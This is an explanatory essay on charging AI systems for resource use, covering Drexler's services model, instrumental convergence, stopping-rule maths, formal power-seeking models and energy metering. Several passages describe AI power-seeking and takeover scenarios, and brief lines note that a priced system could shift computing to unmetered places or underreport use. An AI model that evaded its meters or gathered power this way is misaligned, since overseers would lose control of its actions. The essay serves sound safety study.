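# Pricing resource use inside an AI system's objective

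## What the claim says and where it comes from

Pricing resource use is a proposal for keeping AI systems from taking more than their work requires. Developers subtract the cost of what a system uses, such as computing time, energy or money, from the score the system works to raise. If an extra hour of computing adds less to the score than it costs, the system has no reason to use it. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) includes this idea in a broader argument that very capable AI can do most of what people want without the drive to acquire resources that many AI safety researchers have predicted.

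Drexler traces a well-known illustration of this prediction to a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and the chairman of Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky considered a system whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess. Although the goal is narrow, turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it, because more computation finds better moves and nothing in the goal counts against using more.

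The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the observation into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. These means include self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's wording conflates two claims: that these means would help with a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Arguments for catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents will pursue the means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. A resource price can likewise keep a system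 from pursuing useful means, even if the system has no scruples, because the means may cost more than their help is worth.

Drexler's report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, notes that people already use AI mostly in the form of services such as translation, image recognition and internet search. Drexler expects the range of services to grow until it covers every task that people want to automate, including developing new services. This full range is called "comprehensive AI services", and it does not require a single central agent with long-term plans of its own. The main example is a superb translation system, which might draw on psychology, history and chemistry but only turns one text into another. Drexler argues that if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only to apply that knowledge to translation.

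### The terms of the argument

An objective is the quantity that people build, train or instruct a system to maximize. A translation system's objective might be a quality score. A service is an AI system that performs a defined task for a client, who judges it on that task. The task is bounded if it has limits in scope, space and time, so that later or remote effects add nothing to the score. For example, once the client has the translated contract, nothing that happens next week can raise the translation's score.

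A resource price is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of a resource used. Suppose that a translation earns up to 100 points for quality and loses half a point for each second of processor time. A translation that earns 90 points for quality and takes 20 seconds then scores 80. A meter has to count those seconds and convert them into a deduction. Any resource use that the meter fails to record does not lower the score.

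A hard cap, by contrast, is a fixed limit, say 60 seconds, at which the environment stops the system or voids its score. Below the limit, an extra second doesn't lower the score, so a system under a cap alone has no reason to stop at 20 seconds if running for 59 would improve its answer even slightly.

### Three conditions

Drexler argues that optimising an AI system harder can narrow its capabilities, whereas writers on AI risk have often supposed that it widens them and increases the danger. His analogy is from engineering. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because fitting a machine closely to one job removes what the job does not use. For AI, the argument applies only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalises both resource consumption and off-task effects, i.e. changes in the world that the task did not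 call for.

Bounding the task means the objective places no value on remote or long-term effects, though the system may still cause them by accident. Penalising resource use and unwanted effects goes further, because stronger optimisation then reduces both. Removing the conditions one at a time shows why the argument needs all of them.

Putting a price on resources does little to limit a system's resource use unless its task is also bounded. Drexler describes, for a different purpose, a system with read and write access to the internet whose objective is to maximise the net flow of money into certain accounts. Because the flow is net, the objective already subtracts what the system spends. The system would pay for every processor it rented, but it could still gain by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid to raise the value of a bet on falling prices. It would keep acquiring resources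 as long as each purchase returned more than it cost, and because the objective is open-ended, those returns would count however late they came.

Minsky's chess player shows what happens without the resource charge, even when the task is as narrow as a single game. A deadline would help by limiting how much hardware the system could acquire, but until then the system would have no reason to leave any reachable processor idle. Drexler writes that in tasks of bounded scope and duration the pursuit of longer-term instrumental subgoals "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources". The lack of net benefit follows from the bound, but the waste matters to the system only if its objective counts it. Otherwise the system is indifferent to useless acquisitions and has reason to make even slightly useful ones.

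If an objective penalises resource use but not off-task effects, saving resources can itself cause harm. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it induces tumours in every human being because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The instruction to hurry in effect puts a heavy penalty on time, which makes the atrocity attractive. Thorstad thinks the story unlikely, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked whether it would do such a thing, refused and gave the right moral reasons. That is some evidence about how language models interpret a careless instruction, but it does not change what the instruction would reward if taken literally as an objective.

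Drexler's claim has three conditions, one of which is the resource charge. Shortening the claim to "cost-effective systems take no surplus" drops the other two, which provide most of the reason for believing that the system is safe, since a profitable fraud can also be cost-effective.

Drexler later came close to the maxim in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a winter 2025–26 summary of two years of essays, which states that "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". (According to a note on the post, the AI model Claude extracted and summarised the core ideas, and Drexler steered the drafts and edited the result.) One commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called this "flatly false" because many optimisation problems involve maximising something, such as when a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible.

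As a general statement about optimisation, the sentence is indeed false. It is more defensible in context, because it begins with bounded tasks and with finishing an assignment on time and on budget. If someone has fixed the job and the standard it must meet, the best way to do it is the one that uses the fewest resources. If the standard can rise, the best result may well use more. Drexler was more careful in the 2019 report, where he wrote that optimisation "typically tends to" reduce resource consumption and also listed higher throughput and better quality, both of which can increase it.

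The newer writing also relies more on budgets. Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts single agents with organised groups of AI systems, notes that bounded tasks include time and budget constraints. Such a budget is a hard cap, so it gives a system no reason to use less than the cap allows. A commenter on the post asked what would prevent developers from putting the same constraints on a single agent. The question applies equally to prices. Neither a budget nor a subtracted cost requires the system to be a service, so the services model's contribution is the bounded task.

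There is less disagreement about instrumental convergence than one might expect. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and might circumvent constraints to do so. Drexler holds that such goals come from design choices and the structure of tasks, not from high capability alone.

### Where a price can act

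So far the argument has assumed that the system weighs costs and benefits when it plans, which is only one of the places where a price can act. Such a system compares ways of doing a job, estimates what each would achieve and consume, and picks the best balance. The conclusion then follows almost by arithmetic, provided that the system really chooses by the objective its developers wrote down.

Developers can penalize resource use during training by scoring a system's attempts, subtracting points for what each attempt used, and adjusting the system towards the attempts that scored well. The resulting system may be frugal without containing any representation of the penalty. It may also have picked up habits that raised its score in training but don't help elsewhere. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys.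 When keys were plentiful, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests. The agent was very simple, and Thorstad doubts that such errors will become catastrophic in more capable systems with broader training. Still, the agent acquired more of a useful resource than it needed, and a penalty on keys during training would have prevented this only if the lesson had carried over to the new surroundings.

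Developers and their customers also choose among finished products, and they tend to keep the one that does the same job for less. This selection happens outside the system, so it doesn't require a planner that considers costs or a training score that includes them.

Most of Drexler's passages concern training and design. Drexler argues that if developers give computing costs substantial weight, strong optimisation will limit a system's inputs, its size and its scope for off-task modelling and planning. In his view, a perverse plan may then take too much computation to work out, or may need resources that the developers left out for efficiency. He also observes that competitive systems must deliver results in bounded time and with bounded resources, which tends to exclude investment in off-task capacities. The planner that finds no net benefit in a subgoal appears mainly in his discussion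 of instrumental convergence. He does not always mark when he moves between these levels, so a reader can easily take support for one as support for another.

Drexler notes that the weights on computing costs need not match external economic costs, and that developers can choose them to shape the system. Developers have this freedom in training but not in the market, where customers respond to the actual bill. A developer who charges a system ten times the going rate for processor time to keep it narrow may have to compete with rivals who do not. Competition also offers only a modest guarantee. Drexler allows that a service might perform tasks that nobody knows about, but says those tasks "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Unknown tasks can therefore persist if they are cheap or if they help the product succeed.

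### Do useful tasks stay bounded?

Drexler calls the three conditions natural ones for AI services. Early readers had doubts, especially about the bounded task. Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several months of conversations with Drexler. He accepted that many services, such as image classifiers and Google Translate, can be bounded and concerned only with their current task. Combining them is harder, because someone or something has to decide which services to use for a new and complicated task. Ngo expected that an overseer trained to do this would need superhuman planning ability, broad knowledge of the world and arbitrarily long episodes in which to carry out and monitor its plans. If such an overseer pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to achieve it.

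A longer task gives a system more time to recover what it spends on resources. A system that answers one request and stops gains nothing from acquiring a data centre, but one that manages a ten-year project might gain a great deal, even after paying for it.

Drexler's report partly answers this by breaking coordination itself into bounded tasks: consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, and upgrading. Ngo anticipated this reply and thought the real disagreement would then be over competitiveness, meaning whether an overseer assembled from such pieces could keep up with one trained as a whole. He argued that many complex tasks do not separate cleanly, and that end-to-end training was already outperforming designs that people had divided into parts by hand. Neither Drexler nor Ngo could settle this in 2019. Four years later, in *Reframing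 Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

Ngo also worried that companies would remove humans from decision-making. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's execution of it, slows the company down. Firms would therefore have reason to take people out of the process and merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. It is also a hard case for pricing, because shareholder value is what remains after a company has paid its costs. The objective therefore already includes a resource price, yet companies that pay for everything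 they use still expand whenever it is profitable.

Some services fail the conditions in a more ordinary way. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to maximise the length of its conversations. Each exchange may be bounded, and the operator no doubt watches the computing bill, but the user's time is also a resource, and the training objective rewarded using more of it.

Drexler writes that even in a world of well-bounded services, the convergent goals, including resource-seeking, return as "system-level tropisms", by analogy with the way a plant grows towards light without intending to. AI systems typically acquire resources by providing something of value, or by theft or fraud. They avoid being scrapped by being useful, and competition improves hardware and software through many separate projects. The global economy already behaves this way, and he warns against inferring that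 an agent with a will is behind the overall tendency. But the tendency is real, and pricing resources in each service's objective does not remove it. A translation service that uses fewer resources per page can charge less, and if the number of pages then grows faster than resource use per page falls, its total consumption rises.

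## When a price makes a system stop acquiring resources

A price on resources can stop a system from taking everything it can reach. How early the system stops depends on how quickly extra resources become less useful, how much the task is worth, and how long the system has to gain enough from the resources to offset their price. This assumes the system actually uses its objective to plan.

### With no price

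Minsky's chess player could always use more computation to look for better moves, but a maximiser has reason to use every resource it can get even on a task that looks easy to finish. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of painting one car pink. The objective is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the system can never be certain that it has succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It can always do more to improve its chances, such as inspecting the paint again or painting a spare car in case the first somehow doesn't count. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), a maximiser will use all the energy there is.

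Limits on place and time do not make a system stop acquiring resources. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broomstick's only goal is to get one cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras or memory might be wrong. Another bucket of water makes success very slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. The task is bounded in Drexler's sense, but its objective includes no penalty for effort within those bounds.

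Another repair, discussed on Arbital, is to let the system accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The system may then stop after a few buckets, but it may also flood the workshop, because flooding passes the 95% test too. Adding a price on resource use makes the few buckets score better, since the flood takes far more water and effort for almost no gain.

### What a positive price changes

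Suppose the objective awards V points for success and subtracts a price of p points for each unit of a resource the system uses. Resources can at most raise the chance of success from 0 to 1, so they can add no more than V points to the expected score. A plan that uses more than V/p units therefore loses more points than it can gain, and the system would do better to do nothing. With V = 100 and p = 2, the limit is 50 units.

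The one-more-erg argument fails once the improvements get small. Raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.09 points when V is 100. At a price of 2 points per unit of resources, the system should make this improvement only if it takes less than 0.045 of a unit. Later improvements are worth even less, while the price of a unit stays the same.

This works for any positive price, but a small price may leave a very high limit. At a ten-thousandth of a point per unit, the system in this example could in principle justify using up to a million units. The price must also cover every useful resource. If developers charge for energy but not for processor time, the original argument applies again, with one more second of processing in place of one more erg. Finally, the price per unit must not shrink toward zero as the quantity grows. If the first unit costs 2 points and each later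 unit costs half as much as the one before, the total stays below 4 points however much the system takes.

### The stopping rule

The V/p limit is usually far above what the system would choose. A system gains from one more unit as long as that unit adds more benefit than its price, so it should stop where the marginal benefit (the benefit from a little more of the resource) equals the price. Horvitz and Breese (1990) derived this rule in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* for a computer deciding how long to work on a problem. The rule identifies a single best amount if each unit helps less than the last and the price does not fall. Otherwise, there may be several candidates to compare. For example, if a search finds nothing until it has used ten units, the best choice may be either not to start or to continue well past ten.

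Take a task on which each extra unit removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. The net score is

V(1 − e^(−kr)) − pr

where r is the amount of the resource and k sets how quickly it helps. The marginal benefit is Vke^(−kr). Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives

r* = (1/k) ln(Vk/p).

With V = 100, k = 0.5 and p = 2, the system uses about 6.4 units. It earns 96 of the 100 possible points, and the price subtracts about 13, leaving 83. If Vk is at most p, using any amount of the resource would lower its net score, so the system uses none.

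If the task's value V were a million times higher, the system's use would rise only to about 34 units, because every tenfold increase in V adds the same 4.6 units. On a task like this, consumption stays modest even when the price is set far too low.

In other tasks, adding resources improves the result more slowly. Suppose the net score is V(1 − r^(−0.5)) − pr, for r of at least 1. To halve the remaining shortfall, the system must quadruple its resources. The marginal benefit is 0.5Vr^(−1.5), and setting this equal to the price gives r* = (V/2p)^(2/3). With the same V and p as before, the system uses about 8.5 units, not much more than in the first example. But if V rises a millionfold, it uses about 85,500 units.

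If the benefit is linear, so that every unit adds the same amount, there is no intermediate stopping point. The system uses nothing when a unit adds less than its price, and has reason to use an unlimited amount when a unit adds more. When the two are equal, the system is indifferent to how much it uses. The table compares these cases at a price of 2 points per unit, and also includes a logarithmic benefit, in which each doubling of resources brings the same gain.

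| Benefit from r units | Use when V = 100 | Use when V = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: V(1 − e^(−0.5r)) | 6.4 | 34 |
| Inverse power: V(1 − r^(−0.5)) | 8.5 | 85,500 |
| Logarithmic: V ln r | 50 | 50 million |
| Linear: Vr/100 | 0 | unlimited |

In every row, only the ratio of V to p matters, so raising the price a millionfold along with the stakes would restore the original behaviour. But if a developer set the price for everyday jobs and then gave the system a job of enormous value without changing the price, it would be almost irrelevant on the last three kinds of task.

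Small price changes can matter a great deal when the price is already close to the level at which work stops being worthwhile. Horvitz and Breese had in mind decisions such as choosing a treatment while a patient waits. In one of their examples, the full answer is worth 1, k is 0.1 per second and the price of delay is 0.04 per second, so the best time to spend computing is 9.16 seconds. Doubling the price to 0.08 reduces this to 2.23 seconds, about a quarter as long, and at 0.1 the computer should not start at all.

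Language models show both the exponential and the power-law pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated independent attempts by models at the same problems, including 128 mathematics problems given to the Pythia family of models. On any single problem, the shortfall (measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate) shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts increases. If the success rate is averaged over all the problems before the logarithm is taken, the shortfall shrinks only as a power law, because a few problems are so hard that a single attempt almost never solves them. One model that lacked this tail of very hard problems did not show the power law. So a system that must decide in advance how many attempts to make, without knowing how hard its problem is, faces the power law. When the stakes are high, a given price then restrains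 it less than it would if the shortfall shrank exponentially.

Longer-running agents also seem to get diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process). It rated their solutions on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. The solutions kept improving over the whole range, but the rating gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then shrank. If clients valued every rating point equally, the later part of these curves would fall somewhat below the logarithmic row of the table. That is still a weak restraint, because under the logarithmic curve ideal use grows in proportion to the stakes.

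The returns also vary by type of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that larger token budgets bring substantial gains, but that the size of those gains varies sharply between benchmarks. The same price may therefore stop a system early on one benchmark and hardly affect it on another.

### Paying to think

A system also uses resources to decide what to do. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post about agents whose thinking is itself part of the world they act on, illustrates this with a slot machine. Each payment buys a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like and then cash in the best one for its face value. If the tickets are free, the player should keep drawing until one shows exactly 1, which in practice means drawing forever.

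Let each ticket cost c, and let the best ticket so far show x. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, (1 − x)/2. Multiplying these gives an expected gain of (1 − x)²/2. Another ticket is worth buying only if this exceeds c, so the player should stop once the best ticket reaches

1 − √(2c).

At a cost of 0.02 per ticket, the player should accept any ticket worth at least 0.8, which takes five draws on average. Cutting the cost to 0.00005 raises the threshold to 0.99 and the average number of draws to 100. So dividing the cost by 400 multiplies the average number of draws by 20. At a cost of 0.5 the threshold falls to zero, and above that cost the player should not buy any tickets.

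In the post's analogy, the tickets are plans and their numbers are how well the plans would do the job. The system acts once it finds a good enough plan, but it is maximising its net score throughout. The post notes that this has an advantage over building in a "good enough" rule. According to Arbital, a system that accepts any adequate plan might accept one that turns it into a maximiser. A system that stops because its thinking is priced is already a maximiser, so it has no such rule to discard. It may, however, have reason to move its thinking somewhere unmetered. The post adds that once the price of any further computing would exceed its benefit, the best plan may be for the system to switch itself off.

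The question of when to stop thinking is much older than the current debate about AI risk. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968 work by James Matheson and by the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested using the idea to control a chess program's search. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) divides the value of running a program into what the user learns about the problem and the disadvantages of the computation itself. For example, a doctor may get a better diagnosis from a medical program but have to wait longer for it. Horvitz warned that the two parts can't always simply be added together, because each can depend on the other.

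Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then generalized the idea into a rule for choosing computations. As Callaway, Gul, Krueger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning to select computations*, the value of a computation is how much the eventual decision is expected to improve if the system performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act. The slot machine player needs to consider only one ticket at a time, because the player's best ticket never gets worse, so if the next ticket is not worth buying now, no later one will be. In other problems, one calculation alone might never change the decision while two together could, and Hay and colleagues show that a system looking only one step ahead tends to stop too early.

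They also prove a general limit on how much the best policy computes. If each computation costs c, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much better the decision would be if the system knew everything relevant. If that value is 0.3 and each computation costs 0.001, the average is at most 300. This limit has the same form as the V/p limit and also holds for any positive cost.

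In some problems, a price on computation limits only the average amount a system uses. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. The system can run simulated trials of the uncertain option. If successes and failures keep balancing out, the system is no nearer to an answer, and another trial is worth as much as the first. The cost of earlier trials doesn't count against the next one. If the cost per trial is low enough, the best policy has a small chance of continuing for any length of time, and it can spend more on the decision than the decision is worth. Other problems have an absolute limit. When an option of known value competes with one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never performs more than 1/(4c) − 3 computations, where c is the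 cost of each computation. At a cost of 0.001, the limit is 247.

### The accounting period

So far, the system has paid for resources one task at a time and kept nothing afterwards. Now suppose it could buy a $12,000 machine that would save it $6 on every task. If the accounting period is a single task, the purchase loses $11,994. The machine pays for itself after 2,000 tasks, and if the period is 10,000 tasks, the purchase makes a net gain of $48,000. The results differ only because the objective counts more of the later savings when the period is longer.

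Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the objective has no end date but gives each task γ times the weight of the one before, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The savings then add up to 6/(1 − γ) dollars. At γ = 0.99 they are worth only $600, so buying the machine loses money. The purchase breaks even at γ = 0.9995, and at γ = 0.9999 the savings are worth $60,000. An objective that gives the future almost full weight can therefore justify large purchases even when it includes their full price.

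This bears on a well-known mathematical argument about power-seeking. As Thorstad recounts, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain symmetry conditions, most ways of assigning rewards favour actions that keep options open. They then conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for the conjecture, and that a result about most ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards is little help in predicting what a particular agent will do, since it acts on the rewards it has. His objection matters here because a designer who adds a resource charge is choosing the rewards deliberately. Even so, the machine example shows one reason a high γ could encourage accumulation, and a charge does not remove that reason.

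The effect of a price also depends on whether the objective counts what the system owns at the end. If it does, and the $12,000 machine can be resold for $10,000, the effective cost is only $2,000, and the purchase pays off after 334 tasks instead of 2,000. If the objective also counts rent from other users, buying machines may be profitable even if the system never has another task. The system then resembles Drexler's example of one that maximises the net flow of money into an account. For the price to discourage hoarding, the objective has to charge each purchase in full within the period and give no credit for assets or income. The operator, who will run thousands of tasks, can still decide to buy the machine.

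### What formal models assume about cost

Several researchers have tried to prove that capable agents will tend to gather resources or power. Their results depend heavily on what they assume about cost.

The simplest result assumes that resources have no price. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider a system with a set of available plans. If someone adds new plans without removing the old ones or making them worse, the best value the system can achieve cannot fall, because it can ignore the additions. They caution that the best value need not rise and that a trained system may not use its new options well. Acquiring a resource also takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response, and the calculation has to include all of these effects.

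When resources have a price, a system's old plans no longer keep their value after it acquires more. Suppose that a system can earn 80 points with its present equipment, and that renting a server costs 10 points. If it rents the server and carries out its old plan, it is left with 70 points. Using the server would let it earn 85 points, or 75 after rent, which is still less than 80, so the system should not rent it.

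*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reports a closely related result, treating power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another position offers and something more. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had dismissed a similar result as uninteresting, because abilities that cost nothing are by definition never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results also imply some willingness to pay, since an agent will accept at least a small cost or risk to get a resource that improves its prospects whatever its goals are. A token price will therefore not deter every acquisition. Tarsney concedes, however, that one option rarely offers more of everything, because most real choices involve trade-offs.

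In the next model, an agent can recover the resources it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score that depends only on the final state of each region. The agent may need resources to act in a region, and its actions may also produce them. They define a "cheap lunch" as a strategy that needs some resources but eventually recovers them, such as building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin.

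The first theorem is fairly weak. If an agent does not care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there fits with an otherwise optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region or acts on it to produce them. The second theorem adds the condition that the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Every optimal strategy then exploits the region. The third theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region's condition. The agent still exploits the region if its gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

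The third theorem suggests how large a resource charge would have to be. If the best plan without a region's resources scores 80 and the best plan with them scores 95, a total charge of less than 15 will not stop the agent from using them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not include such a charge in their model. An agent that uses a resource gives up only what it could otherwise have done with that resource, and consuming more does not itself lower its score.

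Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates the difference. The world consists of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy and use that energy to change a 0 elsewhere into a 1. Each 1 earns the agent a fixed number of points that depends on its region. When 1s in a region earn no points, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, if there are enough 0s elsewhere.

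Suppose the neglected region contains 100 bits, and there are 100 zeros elsewhere, each worth 3 points if the agent turns it into a 1. If the agent is charged 2 points for every bit it burns, it still gains 1 point each time and burns the whole region. If the charge is 4 points, it burns nothing. As in the earlier linear case, a price that is slightly too low has no effect.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the resources needed to strip the Earth would probably not deter a powerful AI indifferent to humans, since sunlight and living matter make the planet's surface rich in energy. A developer could set a charge much higher than the value of the resources used in extraction, as long as the charge applied to what the system took from the world and not just to the electricity it used.

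*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), models a paperclip-making AI that must spend resources to gain power. People in the model differ in strength from 0 to 1, and anyone can seize everything held by someone weaker. The AI starts with no power. It can acquire strength s at a resource cost c(s), which never falls as s grows and typically rises at an increasing rate. The AI chooses the strength that leaves it with the most resources after it spends c(s) and seizes the holdings of everyone weaker.

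The stopping rule applies here too. Suppose that people's holdings are equal and add up to 1, and that strength s costs s². The marginal gain from strength is then always 1, while the marginal cost is 2s. The two are equal at s = 0.5, where the AI takes half of everything, spends 0.25 on strength and keeps 0.25. If strength cost only 0.4s², the marginal gain would exceed the marginal cost at every level of strength, and the AI would take everything. According to Gans's second proposition, the AI takes everything whenever the marginal gain is higher than the marginal cost at every level of strength, or when the net gain flattens out but is still rising at the highest level.

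Gans measures the cost of power in the same resources that the AI uses to make paperclips. Making paperclips a million times more valuable would therefore not change how much power the AI buys, because the resources it spends on power would become more valuable too. A charge of a fixed number of points would deter the AI less as paperclips became more valuable.

Gans then argues that the paperclip maker might hold back from gaining power even when the marginal cost of power is low. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to accumulate it. Once that specialist became stronger than the paperclip maker, it could take the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would foresee this and never switch it on. The prospect of losing everything acts as a prohibitive cost that nobody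 has to write into the objective. Gans acknowledges that this restraint disappears if an AI can become more powerful by changing itself while keeping its original goal, because it would then go back to comparing the marginal gain from power with its marginal cost.

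## Which resources can be measured and charged

The calculations above assume that a developer can simply count units of a resource. That assumption works for tokens and seconds, but less well for energy and hardly at all for some of the things that would give a system lasting power.

### What a meter needs

A meter must measure use in units that can be added up, such as seconds or dollars. It also needs a record that the system can't write, because the system could otherwise raise its score by underreporting its use. The meter must attribute use to the right system, since charging one system for another's use gives neither a reason to use less. It must also cover every source of the resource. If a system is charged for the processors its developers rent but not for its users' processors, it has reason to move work onto the users' machines.

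Token counts meet most of these requirements. The software that runs a language model counts the tokens entering and leaving the model separately for each request, and the model normally cannot edit the count. Coverage is the weak point, because a model that asks another company's model for help may use many tokens that appear only in that company's count.

Clocks record elapsed time, operating systems record processor time and memory, and banks record spending. These records have small errors when a system is the only user of a machine or an account.

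### Energy and shared hardware

Energy has an obvious unit, the joule, and most AI hardware has built-in power sensors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined more than 70 NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and compared some of them with an external meter. Most readings were within about 5% of the true power, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, whereas NVIDIA claimed an accuracy of 5 watts. The sensors on the A100 and H100, two common data-centre chips, measured power for only a quarter of the running time. With one test load that switched regularly between high and low power, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. Inserting short delays between repetitions brought it below 5%.

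A steady 5% measurement error does little harm. In the exponential example above, a meter that overstates use by 5% effectively raises the price from 2 points to 2.1, so the system uses 6.3 units instead of 6.4.

Leaving part of the machine unmeasured matters more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the GPU sensors in a two-GPU server missed 41–45% of its energy use. The missed energy went to the central processors, memory, fans and power conversion. If a developer sets a price per joule and the meter misses 44% of the joules, a price of 2 points is effectively 1.12. Use then rises from 6.4 units to 7.6 in the exponential example, and from 8.5 to 12.6 in the inverse-power one.

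The missing share hardly varied between coding, mathematics and chat, so a fixed correction would remove most of the error on that server. Such corrections may not work on other set-ups. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regressions to predict total energy from GPU readings, and the average errors ranged from 28% to 44% depending on the model. Some machines provide even less energy data. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven measurement interfaces on a desktop AI computer with an NVIDIA chip and found only one that gave any energy-related reading, which covered only the GPU.

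Even a perfect energy reading for the whole machine would still have to be divided among the requests it served. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and at each step the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for all of them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, found that one step of a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.66 joules with a single request and 9.15 joules with 256, or about 0.04 joules per request.

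No sensor can show how much of the 9.15 joules belongs to a particular request, so the operator needs a rule for dividing it. The standard rule in economics, the Shapley value, charges each request for the extra energy it causes, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. Computing this directly takes a separate run for every combination of requests, or 255 runs for 8 requests and more than 4 billion for 32. Luo, Wang and colleagues found a method that takes much less computation. It charges each request for the energy that its own tokens need, plus an equal part of the shared energy of every step it takes part in. With a correction for requests that arrive at different times, the charges differed from measured Shapley values by a total of 0.4–6.4% of the batch's energy.

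Dividing the energy by token counts gave differences of 13–72%. In one batch, a request with a long prompt and a short answer was charged 356 joules when its fair share was 127. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, estimated that this rule assigns about a quarter of a batch's energy to the wrong requests. Such errors distort both what a system chooses to do and how much it does, if it plans around its charges. It would avoid reading long documents, which use less energy than the meter indicates, and write long answers, which use more.

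One drawback of fair shares is that they depend on who else is using the server. When Luo, Wang and colleagues put the same 32 requests into a batch of 256, the requests' fair shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their previous values. A system cannot control or foresee such changes. A token charge is more predictable, and it tracks energy well within one kind of work but not across different kinds. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, letting a model reason at length before answering raised its token use by 21–75% per problem but changed the energy per token by less than 1%. However, an agent doing coding tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a busy chat server.

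The table runs from resources that operators can count almost exactly to those for which nobody has an agreed unit.

| Resource | Unit | Who records it | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Token | Serving software | Count nearly exact; poor guide to energy across different kinds of work |
| Model and tool calls | Call | Serving software, tool provider | Count nearly exact; calls differ greatly in size |
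| Elapsed time | Second | Operator's clock | Negligible; includes delays the system did not cause |
| Processor time | Processor-second | Operating system | Small on a dedicated machine; hard to divide on a shared GPU |
| Memory | Gigabyte-second | Operating system | Small; programs may share the same memory |
| Money | Dollar | Bank or supplier | Exact for one account; misses gifts and other accounts |
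| Energy of a machine | Joule | Hardware sensors | About 5% for GPU power; GPU sensors alone missed 41–45% on one server |
| Share of a batch's energy | Joule | Serving log and a formula | 0.4–6.4% with step sharing; 13–72% when divided by tokens |
| Human attention | Minute | Timesheets, screen logs | An open window does not show that anyone is paying attention |
| Data | Record or gigabyte | Storage and access logs | Size says little about usefulness |
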